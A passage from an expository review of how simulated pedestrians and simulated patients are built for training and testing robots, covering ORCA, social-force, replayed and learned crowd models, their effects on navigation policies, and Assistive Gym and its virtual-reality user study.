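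*SocNavBench* (2021), a platform for comparing navigation methods, notes that ORCA's guarantee against collisions holds only if everyone uses the same rule. The guarantee also fails if a robot cannot change its velocity as freely as the formula requires, for example because it must turn before moving sideways. The split of the velocity change between robot and pedestrians is adjustable. Because the pedestrians in *SocNavBench* do not react to the robot, the platform set the robot's share to 1 and theirs to 0 when the robot ran ORCA. In the head-on example, the robot would then make the full change of 0.4 meters per second at the first update.

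Developers of ORCA crowds have made different choices about how pedestrians treat the robot. In *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025), pedestrians by default assume the robot will do half of the work of avoiding a collision, although it follows a different method and can still run into them. The same simulator can also make them uncooperative. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes pedestrians who adapt to the robot with others who cannot see it, and varies the ratio between tests. A mixed crowd is more plausible than a uniform one, but the pedestrians in this one never yield late, yield too much or change their minds, as real pedestrians can.

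### Replaying recorded paths

Replaying recorded movement, as Wang and colleagues did with walking-tour videos, needs no rule and preserves habits that hand-written rules rarely include. The recordings in *SocNavBench* come from two widely used collections and show people walking in groups, following each other, pacing and waiting. The platform has 33 hand-picked episodes, which last up to a minute and average 44 pedestrians each.

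If a robot replaced one recorded walker and followed exactly the same path, the other people's recorded movements would still be realistic, apart from any reaction they would have had to a robot. If the robot stops where the original walker kept going, the recording no longer matches how people would behave. The person behind walks into the robot, and someone further on steps aside for a walker who never arrives.

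*SocNavBench* adds a robot to scenes of recorded pedestrians, so the pedestrians don't make room for it. If the robot hits someone, the simulator only logs a collision. The platform assumes that people recorded without a robot were walking where they preferred, and that a considerate robot should not force them off that path. It therefore scores how close the robot comes to each recorded path and how soon the robot and the pedestrian would collide if both kept going.

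This is a reasonable way to measure how much a robot intrudes, but it is strict in a crowd, where people constantly give way to each other. A robot that waits politely in a busy passage may be hit from behind by someone who in reality would have walked around it. *HuNavSim* counts collisions caused by the person separately from those caused by the robot, which would at least make this kind of error visible. Replaying a fixed set of recordings also offers few situations. *SocNavBench* can randomize the robot's starting point and goal, which gives it new routes through the same crowds, but the people in those crowds repeat the same movements every time.

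### Learning how people walk

A learned pedestrian model is meant to keep the realism of recordings while letting simulated people respond to new situations. Xia and colleagues use a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible path remains. The path depends on where the pedestrian and their neighbors have just been and on a map of the surroundings. The model generates five seconds of walking at a time. Because the starting noise varies, the same situation can lead to different paths.

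A second network, the controller, turns the path into movements of a body with 24 powered joints. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward for following the path and another for movements that another network could not easily tell from those of recorded people. Xia and colleagues used 2,848 clips of people walking, running, turning and sidestepping. The simulated bodies obey physics, so they can trip. Even on the recorded clips, the controller stayed close to the original movement in only 64.6% of cases.

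Xia and colleagues tested what the learned paths added by replacing them with paths from the social force model while keeping the same body controller. Across eight scenes with 3 to 15 pedestrians each, the success rate was 88.7% with learned paths and 74.2% with social forces. Learned paths also led to lower rates of collisions between pedestrians (7.8% versus 17.2%) and falls (1.1% versus 5.0%). They were evidently easier for a body to follow. These tests measure whether simulated people can move without falling or colliding, but a crowd could pass all of them and still give a robot far more room than real people would.

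A network that learned only from crowds without robots can treat a robot only as some kind of pedestrian, much as developers do when they add one to the social force model. It may also do badly when a robot behaves as no recorded walker did, for the same reason that the Overcooked clone got stuck. In *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) point out that training a robot in simulation is circular, because it requires a good model of how people interact while walking, which is what developers were trying to create in the first place. They instead recorded 20 hours of walking by 13 people with sensors on their heads, so that robots could imitate the walkers directly, without a human model. However, the recordings show how people make room for another person, not for a machine.

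### A force for the robot

Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, combined a hand-written rule with recordings. Their Social Robot Force Model adds a separate repulsion from the robot to the sum of forces on each simulated pedestrian. They estimated the strength and range of this repulsion from JRDB, a collection of recordings made by a real robot among people.

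To fit the model, they first estimated how strongly pedestrians repel each other, using people who were more than 3 meters from the robot and did not seem affected by it. They then kept those values fixed and fitted the robot's force to people who had passed near it and changed course. The robot's estimated repulsion was about four times as strong as another pedestrian's, with a similar range.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested how well the model predicted where people would walk. For people who had reacted to the robot, predictions were off by an average of 0.75 meters when the model treated the robot as a pedestrian, and by 0.59 meters when it used the new force. They conclude that people keep a different distance from a robot than from each other. This is direct evidence against the common practice of modeling the robot as one more pedestrian. The size of the difference is less certain,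 because they fitted the robot's force only to people whose path the robot had changed. Including people who walked past without reacting, or came closer to look, would have lowered the estimate, though Agrawal and colleagues note that such people were less common in the recordings. They also left out repulsion from walls, because the recordings do not mark obstacles, so the model suits open spaces better than corridors.

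Agrawal and colleagues measured how far a robot pushes people off course by running each scene once with the robot's force and once without it. They compared each person's two paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. They tested four ways of steering the robot, two learned and two conventional, in five scenes. The table gives the smallest and largest average deviation among the four.

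| Scene | Smallest deviation (m) | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot joins two-way sidewalk traffic | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Robot passes through two crossing flows | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| Robot cuts across two-way traffic | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Robot starts inside a circle of people walking to the opposite side | 4.38 | 5.67 |
| Robot passes through a standing crowd | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The choice of scene mattered much more than the method of steering. On the sidewalk, the four methods differed by only 9 centimeters, while the model's predictions of real people were off by an average of 59 centimeters. The two figures are not directly comparable, since some errors cancel out when the same model produces both paths, but a gap of 9 centimeters is still weak evidence that real pedestrians would notice a difference. The measure also counts any deviation as a disturbance. That works in this model because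 the robot only repels people, but a real person may leave their path to see the robot up close.

### What the simulators leave out

Kaur, Liu and Shi (2022), in *Simulators for Mobile Social Robots*, surveyed the available tools and found that none modeled how people react to a robot's presence. For example, a crowd may form around a robot and block its way because robots are still a novelty. Except for *SocNavBench*, which uses recordings, the simulators also used a single model for everyone, although people of different ages, genders and cultures walk differently. Kaur and colleagues wanted simulators to include people with canes and wheelchairs. They also wanted them to show the direction of people's heads, bodies and gaze, which helps an observer tell who is walking together. In the one simulator they tested in detail, the pedestrians were tall boxes. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social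 Mini-Games* (2025) adds that simulators mostly offer open spaces, while the hard negotiations between people and robots take place in doorways and narrow passages.

*HuNavSim* supplied some of the missing reactions a year after the survey by Kaur and colleagues. Besides the regular and impassive pedestrians, it has four types that respond to the robot in particular:

- A surprised person stops and turns to look at it.
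- A curious person slowly walks up to it and loses interest after 30 seconds.
- A scared person keeps far away, because of an extra repulsive force, and walks more slowly.
- A threatening person keeps stepping in front of it for 40 seconds.

These types let a developer test situations that neither ORCA nor plain social forces would produce. But the times are default settings, and the user decides how many people of each type to include. That mix is a guess unless someone has counted such reactions where the robot will work.

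Groups have received more attention. Farina and colleagues added a force that pushes people back if they stray from a box of 4 by 2 meters around the center of their group. It kept together ten simulated museum visitors who would otherwise have trailed through the rooms in a line. *HuNavSim* also has forces for groups, and measures how long a robot spends inside a group's space. Vaglio and colleagues train their robot among standing groups and test it in a room where four groups of three walk toward the center. These methods make groups look right from outside, but a force that holds a group together does not show how friends react when a robot drives between them.

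Some recent simulators focus mainly on what the robot's cameras see. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) combines the social force model and random destinations with natural walking animations, and claims that the resulting interactions closely mirror the real world. The animations can make simulated people look real, but the social force model, a formula from 1995, still determines whether they yield.

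In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) focused on differences between people. They wrote 600 fictional profiles into prompts for a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to generate how each person would act in eight encounters with a robot, for example by slowing down, passing or taking a detour. A fixed formula converted the answers into seven settings, including a walking speed of 0.6 to 1.8 meters per second, a preferred distance from the robot of 0.3 to 1.2 meters, and a reaction delay of 0.15 to 1.2 seconds. When the robot comes near, these settings change the speed and direction the pedestrian aims for, and ORCA computes the actual movement.

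One of Tan and colleagues' populations has 45 people with mobility needs, who have a lower top speed. This covers only part of what Kaur and colleagues asked for. The simulation represents a wheelchair user as a disc, like everyone else, and nobody walks in a group. Tan and colleagues deliberately kept demographic details out of the profiles, so age and culture play no direct part. They also warn that the populations are artificial and do not describe any real city or culture, since no measurements link the profiles to how real people move.

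In their main experiment, they gave a deadline to each of 202 people who had been in little or no hurry, changed nothing else, and compared three ways of steering a robot among them before and after. The deadline reversed 8.6% of the rankings by the robot's travel time, but 22.4% of the rankings by how long the robot delayed pedestrians. People in a hurry lost less time to a robot that dodged late or shared the dodging with them, and more time to one that pulled aside early. A developer who tests only with relaxed pedestrians could therefore pick a robot that is worse for people in a hurry, and often couldn't detect the problem from the robot's own travel times.

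Tan and colleagues also tested a movement rule in which pedestrians respond to visual signs of an approaching collision. They kept the people, their settings and the scenes the same, and compared four populations under each rule. Switching from one population to another reversed 10.5% of the rankings by average pedestrian delay with ORCA, and 35.2% with the other rule. Even a simulator with a realistic mix of people could therefore mislead a developer about which robot suits those people if the rule that moves them is wrong.

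## What robots learn from simulated pedestrians

Changing only whether simulated pedestrians can see the robot during its training can change the share of runs that end in a collision from about 3% to almost 50%.

### Pedestrians who cannot see the robot

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* trains a robot, called JESSI, among simulated people who cannot see it until testing, so during training JESSI must do all the avoiding. It gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for touching a person, ten times the penalty for touching an obstacle.

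The simulated pedestrians never step aside for JESSI during training, so it gains nothing by pushing and cannot pick up the habit of the robot that learned to push through doorways. The collision penalty is the same whether JESSI drives into a pedestrian or a pedestrian walks into JESSI while it stands still, so stopping is not always enough and JESSI has to learn to get out of the way.

A robot trained among simulated people who never make room for it will probably be too cautious, because it has had no chance to learn that it can go first when someone waits. It may take a long detour around a person who has already stepped aside, or the two may wait for each other. The JESSI experiments cannot show how large this effect is, because every version of JESSI trained with simulated people who could not see it.

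They also show little about how well JESSI avoids people who overlook it, because the people in the tests can see the robot. In nine kinds of scenes with up to ten people, JESSI's three versions reached the goal in 94% to 95% of runs and hit a person in at most 0.3%, but the seven other methods also hit a person in at most 1.1%. In a second, more open setting, none of the 12 methods hit a moving person. One of them was the Dynamic Window Approach, a classic planner that treats people as moving shapes. When pedestrians step aside, a low collision count is little evidence that the robot avoids them.

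Two other studies trained the same kind of policy both ways and tested each version with both kinds of pedestrian. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 20 ORCA pedestrians in a square 12 meters wide. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) built on the same policy and simulator, so its result is not fully independent of the first. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and, for the later study, the robot's average path length in successful runs.

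| Pedestrians in training | Pedestrians in testing | Collisions, Yao and colleagues | Collisions, Santjoko and colleagues | Path (m), Santjoko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the robot | Ignore the robot | 2.9% | 2.8% | 16.5 |
| Ignore the robot | Avoid the robot | 0.1% | 0.0% | 16.2 |
| Avoid the robot | Ignore the robot | 49.5% | 40.5% | 11.6 |
| Avoid the robot | Avoid the robot | 0.9% | 0.8% | 10.7 |

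The robot trained among people who avoided it drove almost straight to its goal and relied on them to move. When they didn't, it hit someone in 40% to 50% of runs. The robot trained among people who ignored it hardly ever hit anyone in either test, but its trips were longer. Among people who avoided it, it traveled 52% farther than the other robot and took about five and a half seconds longer. Its path was only 30 centimeters shorter there than among people who ignored it, so it barely used the room that people made for it.

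If a developer doesn't know how people will behave, the invisible robot is the better choice by these numbers, since a detour of a few meters is much less harmful than a collision. Yao and colleagues argue this, and mention people who look at their phones as they walk. But the simulated square has plenty of room for detours. In a narrow corridor, a robot that never takes a gap people offer it may block their way.

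Santjoko and colleagues also trained a robot among crowds of which some avoided it and others did not. It ended up between the two extremes, colliding in 7.8% of runs among people who ignored it and taking a 13.9-meter path among people who avoided it. A robot with no explicit estimate of who will yield tends toward a compromise.

Their own method adds such an estimate. A network uses about two seconds of each nearby person's movement to estimate how likely they are to respond to the robot. The robot then shifts between cautious and assertive driving, giving the most weight to people who are close and ahead of it. This reduced collisions to 4.5% with people who ignored the robot and shortened the path to 11.0 meters with people who avoided it. The estimates were right 85% of the time on average. However, the simulated people all follow ORCA and differ only in whether their calculations include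 the robot. Real people may slow down near a robot because they are polite or nervous, or for an unrelated reason such as a phone call.

### Pedestrians who walk differently

A robot may also meet people whose way of walking does not match the rule it trained with. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, measured this by adding noise to ORCA. Each simulated pedestrian had a deviation value ρ and moved at every step with the velocity

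(1 − ρ) × (ORCA velocity) + ρ × (random velocity)

A pedestrian with ρ = 0 follows ORCA exactly, while one with ρ = 0.5 walks haphazardly and may bump into others. Pohland and colleagues started from SARL, a learned navigation policy from 2019, and made three changes, each on top of the previous one:

- They trained it with noisy pedestrians, and raised the largest possible ρ step by step to 0.5.
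- They added a network that estimates each person's ρ from their recent speeds and accelerations.
- They changed the reward so that the distance the robot should keep grows with ρ, from 20 centimeters for a predictable person to 70 centimeters at ρ = 0.5.

In 500 trials with increasingly noisy pedestrians, all versions had similar success rates when the largest ρ was below 0.3. Above that, only the version with all three changes maintained its success rate. Success fell steeply for the original policy and for a robot that itself followed ORCA, and it also fell for the versions with only the first change or the first two, although they had trained with the same noise.

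Requiring a larger fixed distance did not achieve the same thing. Robots that had to keep more than 10 centimeters from everyone often ran out of time, while robots with no required distance often collided. A distance of 10 centimeters worked well only when there was little noise.

Real pedestrians don't walk with random noise, so Pohland and colleagues also tested the policies in 100 scenes with up to 20 pedestrians, some following ORCA, some following an older learned policy, and some walking straight ahead whatever happened. The original policy collided with people 153 times. Training with noise reduced this to 39, adding the estimator raised it to 84, and adding the new reward lowered it to 28. Pohland and colleagues suspect that the estimator alone led the policy to learn false patterns from the artificial noise.

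Most of the improvement therefore came from practice with pedestrians who were less realistic than the original ones. As in Overcooked, variety helped even when the simulated humans did not closely resemble real ones. The full version succeeded in 87% of the scenes, against 85% for the version with noise alone, a difference of two scenes. Its advantage was clearer in the hardest tenth of the scenes, where it spent 31% of the time inside someone's personal space, compared with 38% for noise alone and 48% for the original policy. The full version still collided with someone in 11% of all scenes.

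The estimator measures how far a person's behavior departs from ORCA, not how dangerous the person is. Pohland and colleagues tried the policy on a small robot with real people, some of whom stood still or stopped. The ORCA pedestrians in training never stood still, so the robot classed these people as unpredictable and kept farther away from them, even though a standing person is among the easiest to avoid. The same robot would probably keep away from nearly everyone in a waiting room, and Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that extra distance works poorly in tight spaces.

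Yao and colleagues used a related idea in a robot that predicts where each person will go and avoids a larger area around anyone whose recent movements it predicted badly. They trained its policy and several others among ORCA pedestrians, then changed the pedestrians in three ways. The table shows success rates for their policy and for SafeCrowdNav, an earlier learned policy.

| Pedestrians in testing | SafeCrowdNav | Yao and colleagues |
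|---|---|---|
| As in training | 89% | 97% |
| One in five can walk at up to 2 m/s | 70% | 87% |
| Close groups | 76% | 94% |
| Social force model instead of ORCA | 91% | 99% |

Fast walkers and groups made the task harder, but switching to social-force pedestrians made it easier for every learned policy in the study. ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and pass closer to each other, so a robot that can cope with them can easily handle social-force pedestrians. A developer who trains with one rule and tests with another may therefore get a reassuring result only because the second rule is easier. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) found similar weaknesses in a robot that follows a particular person through a crowd. Its policy was most likely to fail in dense, fast crowds and when people turned suddenly or walked in close groups.

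The number of simulated people can also change which mistakes a robot makes. *TASC* (2026), on service robots, compared a policy always trained with seven pedestrians to one trained with crowds of varying size. In tests with five pedestrians, the seven-pedestrian policy hit people less often (3.5% of runs versus 4.5%) but hit walls about three times as often (6.0% versus 1.9%). The seven-pedestrian policy comes from a single training run, so the difference might not recur.

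### Pedestrians from walking-tour videos

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between recorded and rule-driven pedestrians. Their 44 walking-tour videos come from 29 cities, and they tested their policies on 2,155 short clips from cities not used in training. They trained three versions of the robot in the same streets. In the first, pedestrians replayed their recorded paths. In the second, social forces pulled each pedestrian along the recorded path but pushed them away from the robot and from each other. In the third, pedestrians followed Trajectron++, a neural network trained on the training videos to predict how people walk, taking the robot's movements into account.

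The table gives success rates. The last column comes from Arena, a separate simulator with photorealistic streets and social-force pedestrians that react to the robot. All three versions trained longer for that test.

| Pedestrians in training | Tested with replay | Tested with social forces | Tested with Trajectron++ | Tested in Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 91.4% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
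| Social forces | 75.6% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 58.1% |
| Trajectron++ | 90.0% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 70.0% |

The robot that trained with social-force pedestrians did worst even among social-force pedestrians. In the video streets, it hit one of them in 7.6% of runs, compared with 1.8% for the robot that trained with replay. Training evidently did not find the best response to these pedestrians, or the result would have been the reverse. One plausible reason is that pedestrians who back away from a robot give it little practice in dodging.

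Wang and colleagues attribute the replay robot's advantage to the variety of real human movement, and their tests with less video support this. With a quarter of the videos, success fell to 81.8%, and collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 13.5%. But replayed pedestrians differ from the social-force ones both in following real paths and in ignoring the robot. Separating these two effects would require social-force pedestrians that ignore the robot, as JESSI's do in training, and Wang and colleagues did not include any. The results with visible and invisible robots suggest that being ignored could account for much of the gap. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Trajectron++ pedestrians could also respond to the robot, and the robot that trained with them did almost as well as the replay robot in the video streets.

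Wang and colleagues give margins of error that account for the number of test clips but not for variation between training runs, which can be large. When Yao and colleagues tested an earlier policy called CrowdNav++ among groups, its success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across training runs that differed only in their random numbers.

A penalty meant to make a robot more considerate can have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty that grew as the robot came closer than 1.2 meters to a person, collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5% of runs, and the robot spent more than twice as long within that distance. The researchers do not explain why.

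### Why the person with the camera fails the test

Wang and colleagues also moved the simulated robot along the path of the camera that had filmed each clip. The simulator registered no collision in only 72% of clips, a collision with a pedestrian in 21%, and a collision with an obstacle in 7%. The people who filmed these tours surely did not bump into pedestrians that often. Wang and colleagues do not explain the figure, but several explanations are plausible given their set-up.

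The first is the shape of the bodies. The simulator represents the robot as a rectangle of 70 by 50 centimeters and a pedestrian as a disc, apparently 25 centimeters in radius. If the long side of the rectangle points forward, the simulator registers a collision when the robot's center comes within 60 centimeters of the center of a person directly ahead, or within 50 centimeters of someone alongside. People in a busy street walk closer together than this, and they turn their shoulders to squeeze past each other, which a rectangle cannot do.

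The rectangle is also centered on the camera, which people on walking tours often hold out in front of them. Its front edge would then be well ahead of the person's body. The positions are estimates from video recorded without a depth sensor, and an error of 20 centimeters is enough to turn a close pass into a collision. When the program loses track of people for up to eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, it fills in their positions with estimates.

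After longer training, the replay robot succeeded in 92.6% of the same clips, but this does not mean that it walks better than the people who filmed them. It has learned to pass a test that people walking normally often fail. A robot that trains with oversized or misplaced bodies may learn to leave more room than people do and to refuse gaps that they would readily use. The pedestrians' paths are real, so the error does not come from how they move.

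### How the population changes which robot looks best

In *PopNavShift*, Tan and colleagues compared three hand-written steering methods that do not learn, and changed only the people around the robot. The first dodges late, the second pulls aside early and waits, and the third follows ORCA.

Tan and colleagues formed eight populations from the 600 fictional people. One was the whole set, and another was a crowd in which everyone had the same median settings. Four were each limited to one kind of person: those under time pressure, those with mobility needs, those with a cautious style and those with little trust in robots. The last two consisted of the same 202 people with and without a deadline. The researchers ran 312 encounters on sidewalks, at crossings and in narrow passages with every combination of population and steering method, for a total of 7,488 runs. They also ran each encounter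 with every population but no robot, another 2,496 runs, to calculate how much the robot delayed each pedestrian.

The robot that followed ORCA caused the shortest average delay to pedestrians (0.65 seconds), but it ran into walls and other fixed objects in 7.1% of runs. The robot that dodged late reached its goal most often (90.3% of runs) but caused the longest average delay (1.25 seconds). The robot that pulled aside early hit pedestrians most often, in 5.4% of runs, and ran out of time in 13%. For each method, the most delayed tenth of pedestrians lost about four times as much time as the average pedestrian.

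The deadline reversed 23.9% of rankings by the delay to the unluckiest tenth. It reversed rankings by average delay about as often, and rankings by the robot's travel time far less often. The pattern was similar across all 28 pairs of populations and when a second language model answered for the 202 people. The exact percentages are less stable. In a smaller set of encounters, using a simpler formula to turn answers into walking styles raised the share of reversed rankings by average delay from 24.5% to 37.5%.

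These figures count how often two methods swap ranks, regardless of the size of the difference between them. Average delays differ by only 0.2 to 0.6 seconds between methods, while the robot's travel times differ by 1.3 to 5.5 seconds, so a small disturbance can reverse rankings by delay more easily. Tan and colleagues also assigned the walking styles to the fictional people at random, so that style no longer matched profile. Reversals by average delay fell from 28.4% to 19.8%, which suggests that much of the effect does not depend on the people's profiles.

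Passage width also mattered. A method's average delay varied by 2.2 seconds between populations in passages 1.8 meters wide, compared with 0.5 seconds in passages 4.2 meters wide, partly because robots failed more often in narrow spaces.

The consequence for learning robots has to be inferred, but the inference is reasonable because training also chooses between ways of driving, based on their reward. The mix of simulated people may not matter much if the reward counts only the robot's own progress, but if it also counts the time that pedestrians lose, the mix could determine whether the robot learns to pull aside or keep going. A developer who wants a considerate robot would then need a better human model than a developer who only wants a fast one.

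Tan and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated people on real pedestrians, so none of the percentages measures how often a real deadline would change a real ranking.

### How much of the evidence involves real pedestrians

Of these experiments, only the robot trial by Wang and colleagues produced numerical results from tests with real people. A four-legged robot made ten runs indoors and ten outdoors, each toward a goal 8 to 10 meters away, while people walked through five scripted encounters with it. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 30 centimeters of anyone.

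The robot trained with replayed pedestrians succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. It failed once, indoors, when a person walked toward it and its speed limit of half a meter per second kept it from getting out of the way in time. The Trajectron++ version succeeded in 15 runs, and a conventional planner that ignored how fast people were moving succeeded in 8. The lead over the planner is unlikely to be luck. The lead over the Trajectron++ version is less certain, because two equally good robots would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time.

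The trial left out the robot trained with social forces, so the largest difference in the simulated tests has not been tested with people. The encounters were also scripted. The robot had to detect and avoid real people, but they walked along agreed paths, so the trial did not show what a surprised passer-by would do.

Santjoko and colleagues also tested a real robot with virtual pedestrians and counted its successes. The policy that adapted to each pedestrian succeeded in all 30 runs, and the one trained only with pedestrians who avoided the robot succeeded in 23. They showed the same behavior with real people told either to yield or to keep walking, but did not count the results. The researchers told the robot who would yield, so it did not have to infer this. JESSI also ran on two real robots, and the policies of Pohland and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues each ran on one. These runs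 also lacked counts of how encounters with people ended.

Recordings give some idea of how people behave when nobody has told them what to do. Santjoko and colleagues tested their estimator with PeRoI, a collection of pedestrian paths from two outdoor sites. Of 226 labeled people near a moving robot, 149 walked on without reacting, 59 avoided it and 18 approached it. Most of them behaved more like simulated pedestrians who cannot see the robot than like ones who always make way, although some of the 149 may have had no reason to react. About a quarter did make room, so a developer could not safely assume either extreme.

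The estimator performed worse on these people than on simulated ones. Santjoko and colleagues excluded the 18 who approached the robot, retrained the estimator on most of the remaining people, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

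## Simulated patients for robots that give physical care

A robot that feeds or washes people has to touch them, so a simulated patient needs limbs, joints and a head at a realistic height. A simulated pedestrian can be a disc, because the robot's task there is to avoid touching anyone. Developers must also decide whether the patient holds still, helps or gets in the way while the robot works.

### The patient in Assistive Gym

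Erickson and colleagues built the patient in Assistive Gym from simple rigid shapes, connected by 40 movable joints in the head, torso, arms, waist and legs. How far one joint of a real arm can turn depends on the position of the others, so separate limits for each joint would allow poses that no arm can reach. Assistive Gym therefore uses a neural network, trained on recordings of real movement, to check at every time step whether the pose of each arm is possible. If it isn't, the simulator returns that arm to its previous pose.

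The impairments follow simpler rules. A tremor shifts the head or arm up to 20 degrees from its intended position, switching sides at every time step. Weakness reduces the maximum strength of the joints to between 25% and 100% of normal, and a limited range of motion reduces the joints' range to between 50% and 100% of normal. Each simulated patient has exactly one of these impairments, though a real patient can have all three.

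With a patient who tries to hold still, drinking, scratching and bathing work much like the feeding task:

- In the drinking task, the robot holds a cup of small spheres that represent water. It earns reward for bringing the cup to the mouth, tilting it and getting spheres into the mouth.
- In the scratching task, the simulator picks a random point on the patient's right arm. The robot earns reward for bringing its tool close to that point and making small scratching movements there with less than 10 newtons of force.
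- In the bathing task, the patient lies in bed with markers every 3 centimeters on the right arm. The robot earns reward for moving a washcloth closer to the body and wiping markers off.

For drinking, the robot makes the same observations as for feeding. For scratching and bathing, it observes the positions of the patient's shoulder, elbow and wrist instead of the head. One set of weights determines the penalties for speed, force and spills, so every simulated patient has the same tolerance for them.

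Erickson and colleagues then tested simulated patients who learned alongside the robot and could help it. These patients were just strong enough to lift an arm or the head against gravity. The table shows success rates in simulation for whichever of the four robots earned the most reward.

| Task | Patient holds still | Patient trained to help |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
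| Scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |

Help from the patient raised the success rate by an average of 30.4 percentage points. Some patients learned to rotate an arm so the robot could reach an itch underneath. However, each robot was tested with the partner it had trained with, much like the self-play agents in Overcooked, so these scores measure only how well pairs that trained together perform. Erickson and colleagues left out a sixth task, lifting a patient's arm back onto the bed, because the active patient could often do it without the robot.

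### Testing the robots in virtual reality

*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) let real people take the simulated patient's place without putting a real robot near them. Participants wore a virtual reality headset, held a controller in each hand, and sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a hospital bed. The software adjusted the simulated body to each participant's height and made it follow their movements. Participants could see the robot's arm coming and respond by leaning toward it, turning their head or reaching out.

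The researchers trained slightly modified versions of the original policies for four tasks and two robots. The PR2 is a two-armed robot on wheels, which the simulator places in a good position near the patient. The Jaco is a single arm, mounted on the wheelchair or on a nightstand. All the simulated patients held still during training. When members of the lab tried the policies in virtual reality, the robots often failed to approach the person they were supposed to scratch or wash.

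The researchers traced the failures mainly to two features of the simulated body. Its torso had one fixed height for men and another for women, and its waist position never varied. They therefore trained a second set of policies with torso heights, measured from the hipbone to the center of the head, of 50 to 70 centimeters for men and 44 to 64 for women. The three waist joints each started at a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The patients still did not move, and the rest of the training was unchanged.

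Four women and four men aged 19 to 24 took part in the formal study, which was open only to able-bodied people. Each tried every combination of task, robot and policy once, in 20-second trials. Depending on the task, success meant getting at least 75% of the food or water into the mouth, making 25 scratching movements near the itch, or wiping off 30% of the markers. The table gives success rates.

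| Robot and task | Original policy, simulation | Original policy, people | Revised policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2, feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| PR2, drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| PR2, scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| PR2, bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| **PR2, average** | **46%** | **50%** | **55%** |
| Jaco, feeding | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Jaco, drinking | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Jaco, scratching | 48% | 0% | 62% |
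| Jaco, bathing | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| **Jaco, average** | **46%** | **16%** | **37%** |

In simulation, the PR2 and the Jaco had the same average success rate. With people, the original Jaco policies failed every trial of drinking, scratching and bathing. In one scratching trial, the Jaco moved behind the wheelchair, and in one bathing trial, the PR2 moved away from the person. The PR2 did better at feeding and giving drinks with people than in simulation, perhaps because people could bring their mouths to the spoon or cup. A simulated patient who holds still can therefore make a robot look either better or worse than it is.

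The revised policies did better overall, but not on every task. The Jaco's success rate at feeding fell from 63% to 45%, and neither robot ever wiped off enough markers to succeed at bathing. The average bathing reward still rose from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco.

Some of these percentages, including 45% and 42%, are impossible with eight trials. Each participant also had a practice trial before each task, always with a revised policy and a randomly chosen robot. All the figures for the revised policies fit if the averages include these practice trials. The Jaco's 45% at feeding, for example, would be 5 successes in 11. The paper does not say whether the averages include them. Either way, the drop in the Jaco's feeding success is small enough that it could be due to chance. The practice trials may also have slightly favored the revised policies, because they gave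 participants experience with those policies but not with the original ones.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the statement that the robot had successfully assisted them significantly below neutral for the original policies and significantly above neutral for the revised ones. The average for bathing with the original policies was 1.2. Ratings of comfort, and of how safe participants would feel with a real robot, also rose significantly with the revised policies.

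### Why the simulation gave no warning

Erickson, Gu and Kemp report that the original and revised policies earned similar rewards and success rates with simulated patients, though they give no figures for the revised policies. A developer who relied on those scores would have had no reason to prefer the policies that worked better with people.

A likely explanation is that the original policies had not been trained on many of real people's body positions. When every patient of the same sex has the same torso and an unbent waist, the head and shoulders appear in a narrow range of places. A policy can do well within that range without learning to handle a head 5 centimeters lower. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Testing on simulated patients with the same bodies as those in training does not reveal it.

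Measurements from the study support this. The participants' torso heights differed significantly from those of the original simulated patients (p < 0.001) but not from those of the revised ones (p = 0.29). Their head positions differed significantly from those of simulated patients whose torsos varied but whose waists did not (p < 0.01), but the difference was no longer significant once the waist varied too (p = 0.26).

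A lack of significance does not show that the simulated bodies match real ones, especially with only eight participants. Their torsos measured 51 to 58 centimeters, while the revised patients' ranged from 44 to 70, so the revised model covers the real bodies by being much more varied. Variety similarly helped the robots that trained with erratic pedestrians. The revised policies also changed height and waist angle together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the robots' success.

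The researchers do not report testing the original policies on the revised patients. Such a test might have exposed the weakness without a headset, but only after someone had thought of varying height and waist angle, and the trials with people first drew attention to those two factors.

Virtual reality leaves other errors undetected. Participants saw a spoon approaching but couldn't feel it press against their lips, so they couldn't react to a painful force. They were also trying to help the robot succeed. Erickson, Gu and Kemp note that their policies assume a cooperative patient and that uncooperative movement needs further research.

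### More detailed bodies

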